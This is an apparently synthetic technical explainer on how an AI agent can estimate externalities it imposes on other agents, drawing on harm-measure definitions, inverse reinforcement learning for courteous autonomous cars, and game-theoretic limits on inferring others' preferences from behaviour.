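# How an AI agent can estimate the costs its actions impose on agents it cannot see into

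## What it means to impose a cost on another agent, and what can be observed of it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. Many of those actions affect people, firms or other programs that had no say in them. Economists call these effects externalities, meaning gains or losses that the decider does not bear. An agent that takes externalities into account must estimate how much harm it does so that it can weigh the harm against its own benefit. It must make this estimate without seeing what the others want or what state they are in.

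Suppose a self-driving delivery van could stop for ten minutes across a stranger's driveway. The van's software is the acting agent, which decides whether to stop and needs to know what cost stopping would impose on somebody else. The woman who lives in the house is the affected agent, who may lose by the decision and whose plans, and feelings about them, the software cannot observe. The blocked driveway is a small nuisance if she is staying in, but if she is about to leave for a train, she will miss it. The van's cameras record the same house and parked car in both cases.

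AI agents increasingly encounter other agents they cannot see into. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, though it already listed private information among the main causes of failure between agents. Eighteen months later, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, reported that agents were beginning to interact across organisational boundaries. Some were already dealing with unknown counterparties on the open internet, where no central authority governs both sides.

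### Value and baseline

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, has terms for what an agent stands to lose. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step to represent what the agent wants. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a given situation onwards. This is usually the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum also depends on the agent's policy, its rule for picking an action in each situation.

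Suppose the woman's reward function assigns −2 to the nuisance of a blocked driveway and −20 to a missed train. (Nobody need believe that she carries these numbers in her head; they summarise what she would choose.) The train leaves after the van has gone, so a count of her rewards during the ten minutes comes to −2 whether or not she has a train to catch. Her value function at the moment the van stops includes the train, and on a day when she has to travel it drops by 22 if discounting is negligible. Imposed cost is therefore a difference in value:

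imposed cost = value under the baseline − value after the action

Both values are the affected agent's. The baseline is the course of events with which the action's outcome is compared, and the cost can't be calculated without one. If the baseline is that the van drives on, the cost is 2 or 22. If a second van would have taken the same spot a minute later, a comparison with what would otherwise have happened puts the cost near zero. If vans have stopped there every morning for years and she plans around them, someone could defend zero again, even though the scene on the street is the same as in the first case.

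Two groups of researchers have tried to define precisely what it means to impose a cost on another agent, and they disagree. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares the action with a named default action. For each way things could have gone, it takes the person's utility (a number for how well off the person is) under the default, subtracts their utility under the actual action, and replaces any negative result with zero. The expected harm is the average of these amounts.

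Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, so if survival counts as 1 and death as 0, both raise average value by 0.3 over no treatment. But Treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived without it, whereas under Treatment 2, 10% of all patients die who would have lived untreated and 40% survive who would have died, a net gain of 0.3. Imposed cost as defined above is the plain difference in average value, so it lets one patient's rescue cancel another patient's death, which their definition of harm does not allow.

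That finer measure requires a causal model as well as outcome statistics. No patient both takes the treatment and goes without it, so the statistics alone cannot determine how many of the patients who died would otherwise have lived. The same problem arises with the van. Once it has stopped, nobody can observe what would have happened that morning if it had driven on, so the software has to estimate that as well as the woman's preferences.

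*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone only if it causes an outcome that is both worse than an alternative would have caused and below the level the person could reasonably expect. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet hardly anyone would say that Batman harmed him. But if Batman is a professional golfer and Robin is his caddy, who has received new clubs at the start of every season, the same decision looks like a harm. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

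*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a formula for the size of a harm. The harm is the default utility, or the utility of the alternative outcome if that is lower, minus the actual utility, and it is never less than zero. Suppose the customary tip on a $100 bill is $20, and each dollar of tip has a utility of 0.01 to the waiter. A diner who has only $5 in cash and leaves $1 does a harm of 0.04. A diner who has $30 and leaves $1 does a harm of 0.19. Where no tip is customary, leaving $1 does no harm. An observer who sees only the $1 tip therefore can't tell how much harm was done.

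Under this approach, Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%, whereas Richens and colleagues find 0% and 10%. The 16% are patients who die after Treatment 1 and would have survived Treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues object that under a no-treatment baseline, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, which they consider absurd. When a doctor neglects a duty to treat, Richens and colleagues would instead use the treatment the guidelines require as the baseline. They would reserve "no treatment" for cases like that of a passing stranger. So both groups leave the choice of baseline to whoever asks the question, and both present this as a strength. An acting agent's estimate of harm then depends partly on judgements about entitlement and custom, which it cannot get from observing the affected agent's losses.

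### The cost-benefit gate

Once a baseline is settled, an agent can apply a cost-benefit gate, a rule that allows an action only if its benefit exceeds the estimated imposed cost, which may be weighted. Suppose stopping across the driveway is worth 10 to the van's operator. The software assigns a probability of 0.8 that she is staying in, in which case the cost is 2, and 0.2 that she has a train to catch, in which case it is 22. The average cost is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 22 = 6. Since 10 exceeds 6, the unweighted gate lets the van stop, for an average net gain of 4.

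The van could also ring the bell and ask, which costs it 1 in lost time. If she answers truthfully, the van stops when the cost is 2 and drives on when the cost is 22.

| Choice | Net result if the cost is 2 | Net result if the cost is 22 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 8 | −12 | 4 |
| Ask first | 7 | −1 | 5.4 |
| Drive on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking yields more than stopping at once, and would do so as long as asking cost less than 2.4. If the two possible costs are replaced with a certain cost of 6, the average stays the same and stopping at once still yields 4, but asking yields only 3 because the answer can no longer change the decision. An estimator that reports only the average of 6 therefore leaves out the information needed to decide whether to ask.

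Rules that ignore averages are even more sensitive to the spread of possible costs. Under a rule that considers only the worst case, the van drives on, because stopping might end at −12 and ringing the bell to ask might end at −1. If the cost were certain to be 6, the same rule would let the van stop. Minimax regret, another rule from decision theory, selects the choice whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Here that choice is asking, which falls short by 1 in either case, while stopping could fall short by up to 12 and driving on by up to 8.

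Another reason not to rely on the average is that it leaves out who gains and who loses. Across a thousand driveways, the benefits exceed the losses by about 4 per stop, but the operator collects the whole benefit of 10 each time, while roughly two hundred residents lose 22 each and get nothing back. Beckers and colleagues make the related point that people judge a public policy that is certain to harm one identified person quite differently from one that spreads the same expected harm thinly over everybody. The gate does not distinguish between these two ways of distributing harm.

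The simplest correction is to give the other agent's losses more weight. If the van counts the woman's losses double, stopping at once comes to 10 − 12 = −2 and is ruled out, while asking first still yields 3.8. Richens and colleagues include such a weight in their decision rule and call it harm aversion. They tested it on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the baseline. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower dose removed 90% of the expected harm and only 2% of the effect. This is one drug and one model, but wherever benefit levels off while harm keeps rising, the acting agent will give up little by using a cautious weight.

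### Whose units?

All of this arithmetic subtracts the woman's 6 from the operator's 10, which assumes, so far without justification, that the two numbers are in the same unit.

The standard way to derive a utility scale from someone's choices, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses choices between gambles. If the woman is indifferent between a certain nuisance and a 1-in-11 risk of the nuisance plus the missed train, then the second outcome is 11 times as bad for her as the first. Her choices fix only that ratio. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states that the scale is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying all her utilities by a positive number and adding a constant changes none of her choices. The constant cancels out when a cost is calculated as a difference between utilities, but the multiplier changes the size of the cost. Her costs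 could be 2 and 22, 20 and 220, or 0.2 and 2.2, and she would behave the same way in each case. Yet on the second scale the van should never stop, and on the third it may always stop. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows the same problem in game theory, where rescaling one player's payoffs leaves a game's strategic structure unchanged but can change the standard measure of how much the players lose by acting selfishly.

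Economists have disagreed for most of a century about whether one person's loss can be compared with another's. Lionel Robbins held in the 1930s that such comparisons require a value judgement, which observation cannot supply. He did not think the dispute mattered much in practice. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins 1997, a reprint of his 1938 comment), he calls the practical implications of his differences with a colleague "very slender". Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951, declaring that such comparisons have "no meaning", as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts. Harsanyi (1955) took the other side in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem shows that if every individual ranks gambles by expected utility, society does too, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then society's utility must be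 a weighted sum of theirs. This supports adding losses up, but it does not provide the weights, and doubling one person's unit of utility has the same effect as doubling that person's weight.

Two parties' losses are easier to compare if both parties value some outside thing in the same way. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) works out when such a thing exists. In the simplest case, one extra unit of some good always adds the same amount to a person's utility, however much of everything the person already has. If that holds for everyone, each person's utility can be measured in units of the good, and differences in utility become comparable. Money is the obvious candidate and minutes of delay are another, but the condition is hard to meet. An extra euro usually means less to someone who has many, and Caradonna and Raines construct a case in which adding up welfare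 in money terms ranks two tax reforms in the opposite order from adding up properly comparable utilities. Sometimes several common units are available and lead to different decisions. Caradonna and Raines also caution that a common unit does not measure anybody's actual feelings. An agent that counts losses in euros or minutes is following a convention, often a sensible one, and its designers should state which convention it is.

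### What the acting agent can observe

The van's software still needs to estimate probabilities and costs, and it can use five kinds of signal. The most familiar is behaviour. A woman walking towards her car with a suitcase probably has a train to catch, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, turns such clues into numbers. The second is her remaining options, since the blockage does her little harm if the property has another exit, whatever her plans are. The third is physical measurement, such as how many minutes the van blocks the way, which captures the disturbance well but not how much she minds it. The fourth is what she says when asked at the door, though she has reason to exaggerate unless a payment rule makes honesty the better choice for her. The fifth is price. If she rents out the driveway by the hour, her rate indicates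 roughly what losing it for an ordinary hour costs her in euros, but not what losing it costs her on the morning of the train.

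## A car merging in front of a human driver: inferring the loss from movement

On a highway, an automated car can observe little about the drivers around it except how their cars move. Suppose it has to merge in front of a woman in the next lane. She may have to brake, and she can't tell the car how much she minds. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a method that uses movement to estimate her loss and counts that loss against the car's plans.

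Older planning programs predicted where people would drive and kept cars out of their way, which made the cars drive too cautiously. Newer ones also predict how people will react, so a car can cut in front of the woman if its program predicts that she will brake. Sun and colleagues were reacting to their observation that cars with these newer programs had started to cut people off and to inch forward at intersections to go first.

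### Turning movement into weights

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recordings of people driving and a list of features, which are measurable things that drivers might care about. Sun and colleagues used four kinds:

- speed: the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit
- comfort: how abruptly the car accelerates and steers
- progress: the distance to the target lane
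- safety: a number that grows as surrounding cars get closer

A driver's cost is the weighted sum of these features, added up over the whole trajectory. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so drivers prefer lower costs. The researchers choose the features, and the algorithm finds the weights.

To infer the weights from movement, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. Sun and colleagues assume that a driver takes a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(−cost), so a trajectory becomes less likely as its cost rises but never impossible. The algorithm then searches for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable.

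In a made-up example with two features, a driver can either keep her speed or brake when a car merges in front of her. The researchers in the example have recordings of many drivers in a tight merge and in a wide one.

| Merge | Driver's choice | Speed lost | Closeness | Share of drivers | Resulting cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | Keep speed | 0 | 3 | 12% | 9 |
| Tight | Brake | 2 | 1 | 88% | 7 |
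| Wide | Keep speed | 0 | 1 | 73% | 3 |
| Wide | Brake | 2 | 0 | 27% | 4 |

In the tight merge, the odds in favour of braking are a little over 7 to 1. The natural logarithm of that is about 2, so braking must cost 2 less than keeping speed. If a is the weight on lost speed and b the weight on closeness, then 3b − (2a + b) = 2, or b − a = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, such as 2 and 3 or 10 and 11. In the wide merge, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 against braking, so braking costs 1 more than keeping speed, and 2a − b = 1. Both equations hold only if a = 2 and b = 3, which gives the costs in the last column.

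Under the exponential rule, a difference of 1 in loss always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the lower-loss option, so the size of the weights also reflects how consistently people choose. A driver who reacts erratically gets smaller weights than a steady one, even if both dislike braking equally.

Real driving is harder to handle because a driver has infinitely many possible trajectories, and the probability of the recorded one depends on the losses of all the others. Sun and colleagues assume that each recorded trajectory was locally optimal, meaning that no small change would have lowered its loss. They then approximate the loss near that trajectory with a quadratic function, which gives the sum over all the alternatives an exact formula.

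### From the driver's response to the courtesy term

Once the planner has a cost function for the woman, it can work out her best response to each of its plans, which is the sequence of actions that minimises her cost if the car follows that plan. With the weights above, she brakes in the tight merge, at a cost of 7, and keeps her speed in the wide merge, at a cost of 3. The planner assumes she only reacts to the car and doesn't try to influence it.

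Sun and colleagues then compare her cost under the plan with the best she could have done under a baseline:

courtesy term = max(0, driver's cost under the plan − driver's best cost under the baseline)

car's total cost = car's own cost + λ × courtesy term

The weight λ sets how much the car gives up to spare the driver. Suppose the driver's cost is 0 if the car stays in its own lane, 7 if it makes the tight merge, and 3 if it makes the wide one. The car's own cost is 2 for the tight merge and 5 for the wide one. The totals are then 2 + 7λ and 5 + 3λ, so the car picks the wide merge when λ exceeds 0.75. This is a weighted cost-benefit gate applied to a choice between two plans. The tight merge saves the car 3 and costs the driver 4 more, so the car chooses it only if 3 is greater than 4λ.

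Without the subtraction, the car would be penalized for every cost the driver bears, including those it did not cause, and might become too cautious. The zero, like the harm measure of Richens and colleagues, gives the car no credit for leaving someone better off than under the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify it with prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people feel losses more strongly than gains.

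In a one-tenth-scale simulation of the method, both drivers planned ten 0.1-second steps ahead, carried out the first step and planned again. With both cars travelling at 0.85 metres per second, a car with no courtesy term merged into a small gap and made the human driver brake. As the courtesy weight λ rose, the car left more room, until the human driver could keep her speed. At 0.9 metres per second, the courteous car slowed and merged behind her instead. In a left turn across the path of an oncoming driver, the car without the courtesy term turned at once and forced the driver to brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection.

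These results show that the term changes the car's plans in the intended direction, but they can't show that the estimated loss is right, because the simulated driver minimises the same cost function the planner uses.

### Three baselines

Sun and colleagues considered three baselines. In the first, the automated car is absent. In the second, it acts only to minimise the driver's cost. In the third, it carries on as before, for example by holding its speed.

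The choice makes no difference in the lane change or the left turn, because the driver would hold her speed under all three options. It does matter when a human driver is about to turn right and the automated car is coming from her left, going straight.

| Baseline | Her best course under the baseline | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Car absent | Turn at once | The driver |
| Car helps | Turn at once while the car gives way | The driver |
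| Car carries on | Slow down and let the car pass | The automated car |

If the baseline assumes the car carries on, it already includes her slowing down, so driving past her adds nothing to the courtesy term. Braking for her would only add to the car's own loss. Under the other two baselines she would have turned at once, so making her wait counts as a loss, and in the simulation that loss was large enough for the car to yield. Two designers who agree on how much she loses by waiting could therefore choose different baselines and build one car that yields and one that doesn't.

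Sun and colleagues call the first baseline very generous, and doubt that the second is fair when the automated car has a passenger with needs of their own. The third looks more even-handed, but under its formula the planner resets it at every step to whatever the car was doing a moment earlier. A car that squeezes a driver gradually could therefore impose a large loss in small steps, because the planner would compare each step with a baseline that already includes the earlier ones.

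The helpful baseline can also produce strange behaviour. In another simulation, an obstacle forces the automated car to borrow the oncoming lane of a two-way road. With a high enough λ, the car first backs up to block a third car behind it, so that the oncoming human driver can pass undisturbed. The third car has no human driver in this scenario, and the automated car gives its delay no weight. Sun and colleagues concede that this behaviour may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to many people at once is still an unsolved problem.

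On a real road, right of way would often decide who goes first at the right turn, but none of the three baselines includes it. As with the waiter's tip, the woman's loss depends partly on what she was entitled to expect. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which uses the same kind of courtesy term to predict how people merge, accounts for entitlement by letting the list of features differ between situations instead, on the grounds that drivers with the right of way probably care less about courtesy.

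### Do people drive as if they cared?

Sun and colleagues used NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle trajectories recorded by cameras on buildings near American highways, to test whether human drivers are courteous in this sense. They took 153 lane changes to the left on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, and learned two cost functions from 100 of them. One had only the four kinds of feature listed above, and the other also had the courtesy term. They then planned the remaining 53 lane changes with each cost function and measured how far the planned paths were from the real ones.

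The version with courtesy came closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the driver behind. Sun and colleagues describe the improvement in fit as significant but show its size only in a chart. They acknowledge that an extra weight nearly always improves the fit to the data used to set it, which is why the test on new trajectories matters.

This is decent evidence that people change lanes as if they wanted to avoid slowing down the driver behind. But the test covers only the merging driver's behaviour. It doesn't measure whether the driver behind was inconvenienced, or by how much.

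The learned weights also give a reason for caution. Both cost functions were learned from the same 100 recorded lane changes, and both have a weight of 1 on progress. But adding the courtesy term cut the weight on speed from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on smooth acceleration from 580 to 67,000. An estimate of how much a driver minds losing speed, relative to losing progress, would therefore differ by a factor of about a hundred depending on whether courtesy was included.

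The learned λ measures how courteous human drivers are, but engineers may want an automated car to show a different level of courtesy. Sun and colleagues suggest setting λ higher than the value learned from human drivers, particularly when the automated car is empty, but they give no general method for choosing it.

### Estimating how much a driver cares about others

The driver's own courtesy also affects how she responds, and drivers differ in this. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated it separately for each driver. They borrowed a measure from psychology, social value orientation, which describes how a person weighs their own rewards against somebody else's. They express it as an angle φ:

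utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

At 0° a driver cares only about her own reward, at 45° she weighs her own and the other driver's rewards equally, and at 90° she cares only about the other driver's. At −45° she is competitive and gains from the other driver's loss.

The software uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn the reward functions from recordings, then estimates the angle while driving. For each candidate angle, it computes the trajectory that a driver with that angle would take in a Nash equilibrium, where no driver could do better by changing only their own trajectory. The closer this trajectory is to the driver's actual one, the higher the probability the software assigns to that angle. It repeats the calculation as new observations arrive.

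Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on 92 merges from another part of the NGSIM collection, recorded on US Highway 101. Their baseline was a simple program that treats other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes, and they scaled its squared position error to 1. A game model with purely selfish drivers reduced the error to 0.947. Using the best fixed angle for each interaction reduced it to 0.821, and re-estimating the angle throughout reduced it to 0.753. The 25% improvement they report is relative to the baseline. Compared with the selfish game model, re-estimating the angle cut the error by about 20%.

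The angle improves predictions of whether a driver will yield, but it does not measure how much she loses by yielding. The online procedure holds the reward functions fixed and varies only the angle, so a driver who drops back out of kindness may look the same as one who has plenty of time. In one recorded merge, a driver appears selfish while refusing to open a gap, prosocial about three seconds later when he drops back, and selfish again once the other car is in. Such quick changes suggest that the estimated angle is affected by features of the situation that the reward functions leave out.

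Another problem is that the car learns most about a driver when it is already in her way. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was inaccurate before the cars interacted, quickly became accurate while they did, and drifted away from the true value afterwards.

The automated car may also use what it learns about a driver at her expense. In a simulated left turn, it lets two selfish drivers pass and then turns in front of an altruistic one, who slows down for it. This is efficient, since the car can't turn in heavy traffic unless somebody yields, but the loss falls on the driver most willing to yield. Schwarting and colleagues allow designers to give the automated car its own angle, and a prosocial setting would make it count the human driver's reward as well as its own.

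### How well the assumptions hold up

To simplify the problem, Sun and colleagues assume that the courteous planner already has the woman's cost function when it meets her. In practice, a car that meets a stranger would have to start from weights learned from other people, so it would give a driver who is late for a flight the same weights as one out for a Sunday drive. Their simulated car also looks only one second ahead, so the costs it adds up would not include a missed exit or the missed train in the driveway example.

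The method also assumes that braking reveals a loss and that drivers choose their movements to minimise a cost. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior* contrasts game-theoretic models, which assume rational drivers who maximise utility, with gap-acceptance models, in which a merging driver compares the available gap with a personal minimum. If drivers use such a threshold, their movements reveal the threshold but much less about how bad a smaller gap would be. Even if drivers do minimise a cost, behaviour alone can provably leave a loss undetermined.

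Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested a driver model of this type against real traffic. They rebuilt the model from a 2016 planner by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues used as the basis for their account of how drivers respond. Drones had filmed 5,581 suitable lane changes on German highways. For 2,302 of these, the learning procedure found no usable weights, mostly because it tended to produce weights that rewarded drivers for deviating from their preferred speed.

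Siebinga and colleagues tested each of the 3,279 fitted models in the scene it had been fitted to, giving it the exact future paths of the surrounding cars. Only 40.2% changed lanes as the human had done. Another 26.7% collided with another vehicle, 18.1% stayed in their lane, and 15% left the road. Fewer than a quarter of the original lane changes led to a model that repeated the driver's manoeuvre.

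Some of this may be due to the implementation, which planned only a fifth of a second ahead, took each driver's highest recorded speed as their preferred speed, and used different features from those of Sun and colleagues. But the conditions were favourable, and a cost function whose predicted driver crashes in a quarter of cases is a poor basis for estimating what a real driver loses.

A planner can also predict reactions without a cost function. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) used driving-simulator data to fit linear rules that link a driver's acceleration to an automated car's behaviour. Drivers responded differently depending on whether the automated car yielded, refused to yield or adapted to them. A planner can use such rules to predict that the woman will brake, but not to estimate how much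 she loses by braking.

The most direct check would be to ask the drivers. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) came close to this in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, with a modified version of the Sadigh planner, which has no courtesy term. Twenty people drove in pairs in a virtual-reality simulator and pressed steering-wheel buttons to report how safe they felt. They believed they were always merging with each other, but in half the trials the other car was automated.

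The planner's merges turned out nearly as well as a person's. About 1% of merges between humans and 3% of those with the automated car ended in a collision, which was not a statistically significant difference, and the order in which the cars merged changed only slightly. Yet the participants spent more time watching the automated car and felt safe less often after meeting it. Thirteen of the twenty noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and one described the automated ones as aggressive and reckless. The simulator had no rear-view mirrors, and most of the participants were students or researchers at one technical university, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary traffic. But the results suggest that an estimate based on speeds and gaps can miss part of what a driver experiences.

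Scarì and colleagues did not compare the reported feelings with any loss the planner had calculated, and neither do the other recent studies that collect human ratings. Most of those studies concern people inside the automated car. In *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026) had 144 passengers rate their experience in real traffic as it happened, while sensors recorded signals such as heartbeat and brain activity. The drivers in the surrounding cars gave no ratings.

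Passengers' ratings also suggest that braking doesn't always mean discomfort. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), people continuously rated their comfort as an automated car drove in a calm or a dynamic style, with or without a pedestrian. When the calm car stopped for the pedestrian, comfort dipped slightly and then generally rose, and some participants said the timely braking had increased their trust. A driver who brakes because another car cuts in is in a different situation, but the same deceleration can apparently feel reassuring or alarming depending on why the car brakes.

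Researchers can also ask people to rate merges. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) used an online questionnaire to collect risk ratings of traffic scenes, including 27 in which a car merges and brakes hard. Those 27 scenes combined three starting distances (5, 15 and 25 metres), three speeds and three strengths of braking. Researchers could run the same scenes through a courteous planner and see whether its estimates of inconvenience rise and fall with the ratings. This would test the estimates only against perceived risk, so a driver's lost time would need a separate measure.

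## Two games that are played alike but hurt differently: what behaviour cannot reveal

The merging car estimated a driver's loss from her response. But an agent can suffer a large loss that doesn't change its response at all, even if it is perfectly rational and the acting agent can watch it for years.

Suppose a shop's scheduling software decides where lorries will unload at dawn: in the lane behind a neighbour's house (L) or on the road in front of it (R). The neighbour learns of the decision the evening before and sleeps in his front bedroom (l) or his rear bedroom (r). The software is the acting agent and the neighbour is the affected agent. Two versions of the story give him these payoffs:

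| Where the lorries unload | Game 1: front room (l) | Game 1: rear room (r) | Game 2: front room (l) | Game 2: rear room (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane (L) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Road (R) | 2 | 4 | −8 | −6 |

In game 1 the only nuisance is noise, and he can avoid most of it by sleeping on the other side of the house. In game 2, lorries on the road also shake the whole house, which takes 10 off his payoff in either room. He behaves the same way in both games, sleeping at the front when the lorries are in the lane and at the rear when they are on the road. But moving the lorries from the lane to the road raises his payoff by 1 in game 1 (from 3 to 4) and lowers it by 9 in game 2 (from 3 to −6). If using the road is worth 5 to the shop, a cost-benefit gate with the right figures would allow it in game 1 and forbid it in game 2.

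His mistakes don't reveal which game he is playing either. Under the exponential rule that Sun and colleagues used for drivers, the odds of a mistake depend only on the gap between the two options. That gap is 2 in every row of both games, so he would pick the wrong room equally often in each.

He only ever chooses between two payoffs in the same row, so his choices can't reveal the imposed cost, which is the difference between the best payoff in one row and the best payoff in the other. Adding a constant to all his payoffs would leave that cost unchanged, but the two games differ by a constant that applies to only one of the shop's actions, so the cost differs between them.

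### The nonstrategic component

This is one case of a general result. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) compare every pair of outcomes that differ in only one player's move and record how much that player gains by switching. An equilibrium depends only on these gains, so two games with the same gains have the same equilibria. The gains stay the same if a player's payoff goes up or down by any amount that depends only on what the others do. Candogan and colleagues call this part of the payoffs the nonstrategic component.

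To isolate it, they average a player's payoffs over that player's own options for each choice the others might make. In game 1, the neighbour's averages are 2 when the lorries are in the lane and 3 when they are on the road. In game 2, they are 2 and −7. Subtracting the averages leaves the same table in both games, with his two rooms at +1 and −1 when the lorries are in the lane, and −1 and +1 when they are on the road. He always picks the room that is 1 above the average, so the whole loss of 9 in game 2 comes from the drop in the average from 2 to −7.

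The remainder after the subtraction has two parts, one reflecting common interests and the other reflecting conflict, as in rock-paper-scissors. Together they determine the equilibria. Candogan and colleagues study games in which everyone moves at once. Here the neighbour moves second, but the argument still applies because the shaking changes neither how he compares his options nor the shop's payoffs.

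The hidden part of a game, its nonstrategic component, can be a small share of the whole. If two players have h options each, the game has 2h² payoff numbers, and the nonstrategic component accounts for 2h of them. That is half of the total with two options each and a tenth with ten. But estimating the cost to the affected agent requires that agent's share of the component, which is one number for each action the acting agent could take.

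An externality can lie entirely in this component. If the person it affects can't reduce it, its size depends only on what the decider does, so it is nonstrategic by definition.

Suppose two factories each decide whether to fit a filter that costs its owner 1 and saves the other factory 3. Each saves 1 by going without, whatever the other does, so neither fits one, and both end up 2 worse off than if both had. If a filter saved the other factory only 0.5, both would still go without, but they would be right to, since fitting both filters would leave each factory 0.5 worse off. An observer who sees only that neither factory has a filter cannot tell which case it is.

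Candogan and colleagues prove a broader version of this. For any game that has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, they can change only the nonstrategic component and get a game with the same equilibria, where those equilibria are exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning the ones where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. So we can't tell whether a stable pattern is good for people from the fact that they have settled into it.

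### Preference or mistake?

Inferring rewards from behaviour is ambiguous even with only one agent. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good.

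Watching an agent in different environments removes part of this ambiguity. If the agent always acts optimally, an observer who sees it in enough environments can work out its rewards up to a multiplier and a constant. In the neighbour's case, the observer would still need to see what he does when he can decide where the lorries unload.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a further ambiguity that may remain even when the observer sees the agent in more environments. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. The neighbour's behaviour therefore fits a man who loves noise and always picks the wrong room as well as it fits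 a man who hates noise and plans well, and if he loves noise, the noise benefits him.

The second story seems absurd, but a preference for simple explanations probably isn't enough to identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes very little extra code, so the noise-lover who gets everything wrong is about as simple as the noise-hater who gets everything right. A man with no preferences who just follows his policy is simpler still, since a realistic account of anyone's tastes and biases needs a long program. Armstrong and Mindermann present these results as semi-formal, and the measure depends on the programming language.

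In practice, the problem takes a milder form than software that assumes residents always choose the worst room. Suppose the neighbour spends half the nights in the front room even when the lorries are on the road. The exponential rule implies that the two rooms are equally good for him. But he may mind the noise a great deal and often forget to check the schedule, in which case the software will underestimate how much the noise bothers him. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which no observation can supply. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational, but a designer has to build them into the software.

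### What play does reveal

An observer can also keep every payoff table that fits the observed behaviour instead of looking for a single answer. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, work out how much data this takes. In their setting, two players repeatedly play the same equilibrium of an unknown game, and the observer sees only their moves. The observer counts how often each player makes each move, treats these frequencies as the players' strategies, and returns all the payoff tables for which those strategies form an equilibrium. The equilibrium conditions are linear inequalities, so a computer can easily check whether a given table belongs to the set.

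In one case no fixed amount of data is enough. If the neighbour sleeps in the rear room every night, that room must be at least as good for him as the front one. If he plays an exact equilibrium and sleeps in the front room one night in a thousand, the two rooms must be equally good for him, because a rational player randomises only between options of equal value. These conclusions are very different, but an observer needs about 3,000 nights for a 95% chance of seeing him in the front room even once. If he sleeps there one night in a million, the observer needs about three million nights. Because this probability can be arbitrarily small, Barbara and colleagues conclude that the problem is essentially unlearnable without a further assumption.

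They offer two. The observer may assume that every move a player ever makes has at least some known minimum probability. The number of observations then grows in proportion to

(n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

plus a term for spotting the rarest moves. Here n is the number of moves open to each player, ε is the error the observer will accept in the set, and δ is the accepted risk of a larger error. Alternatively, the observer may allow each player to fall short of their best response by up to α, which makes the number grow with (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α). Halving the accepted error takes four times as much data, and halving α takes twice as much. Barbara and colleagues also prove that no other procedure could do substantially better, at least when ε is small.

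Even a perfect estimate of the set would include both of the neighbour's games. Suppose all his payoffs lie between −10 and 10, and the observer has somehow established that the better room's payoff is always exactly 2 higher than the other's. His best payoff could still be anything from −8 to 10 with the lorries in the lane, and anything in the same range with them on the road. The cost of R therefore lies between −18 and 18, and even those limits come from the assumed range of payoffs, not from his behaviour.

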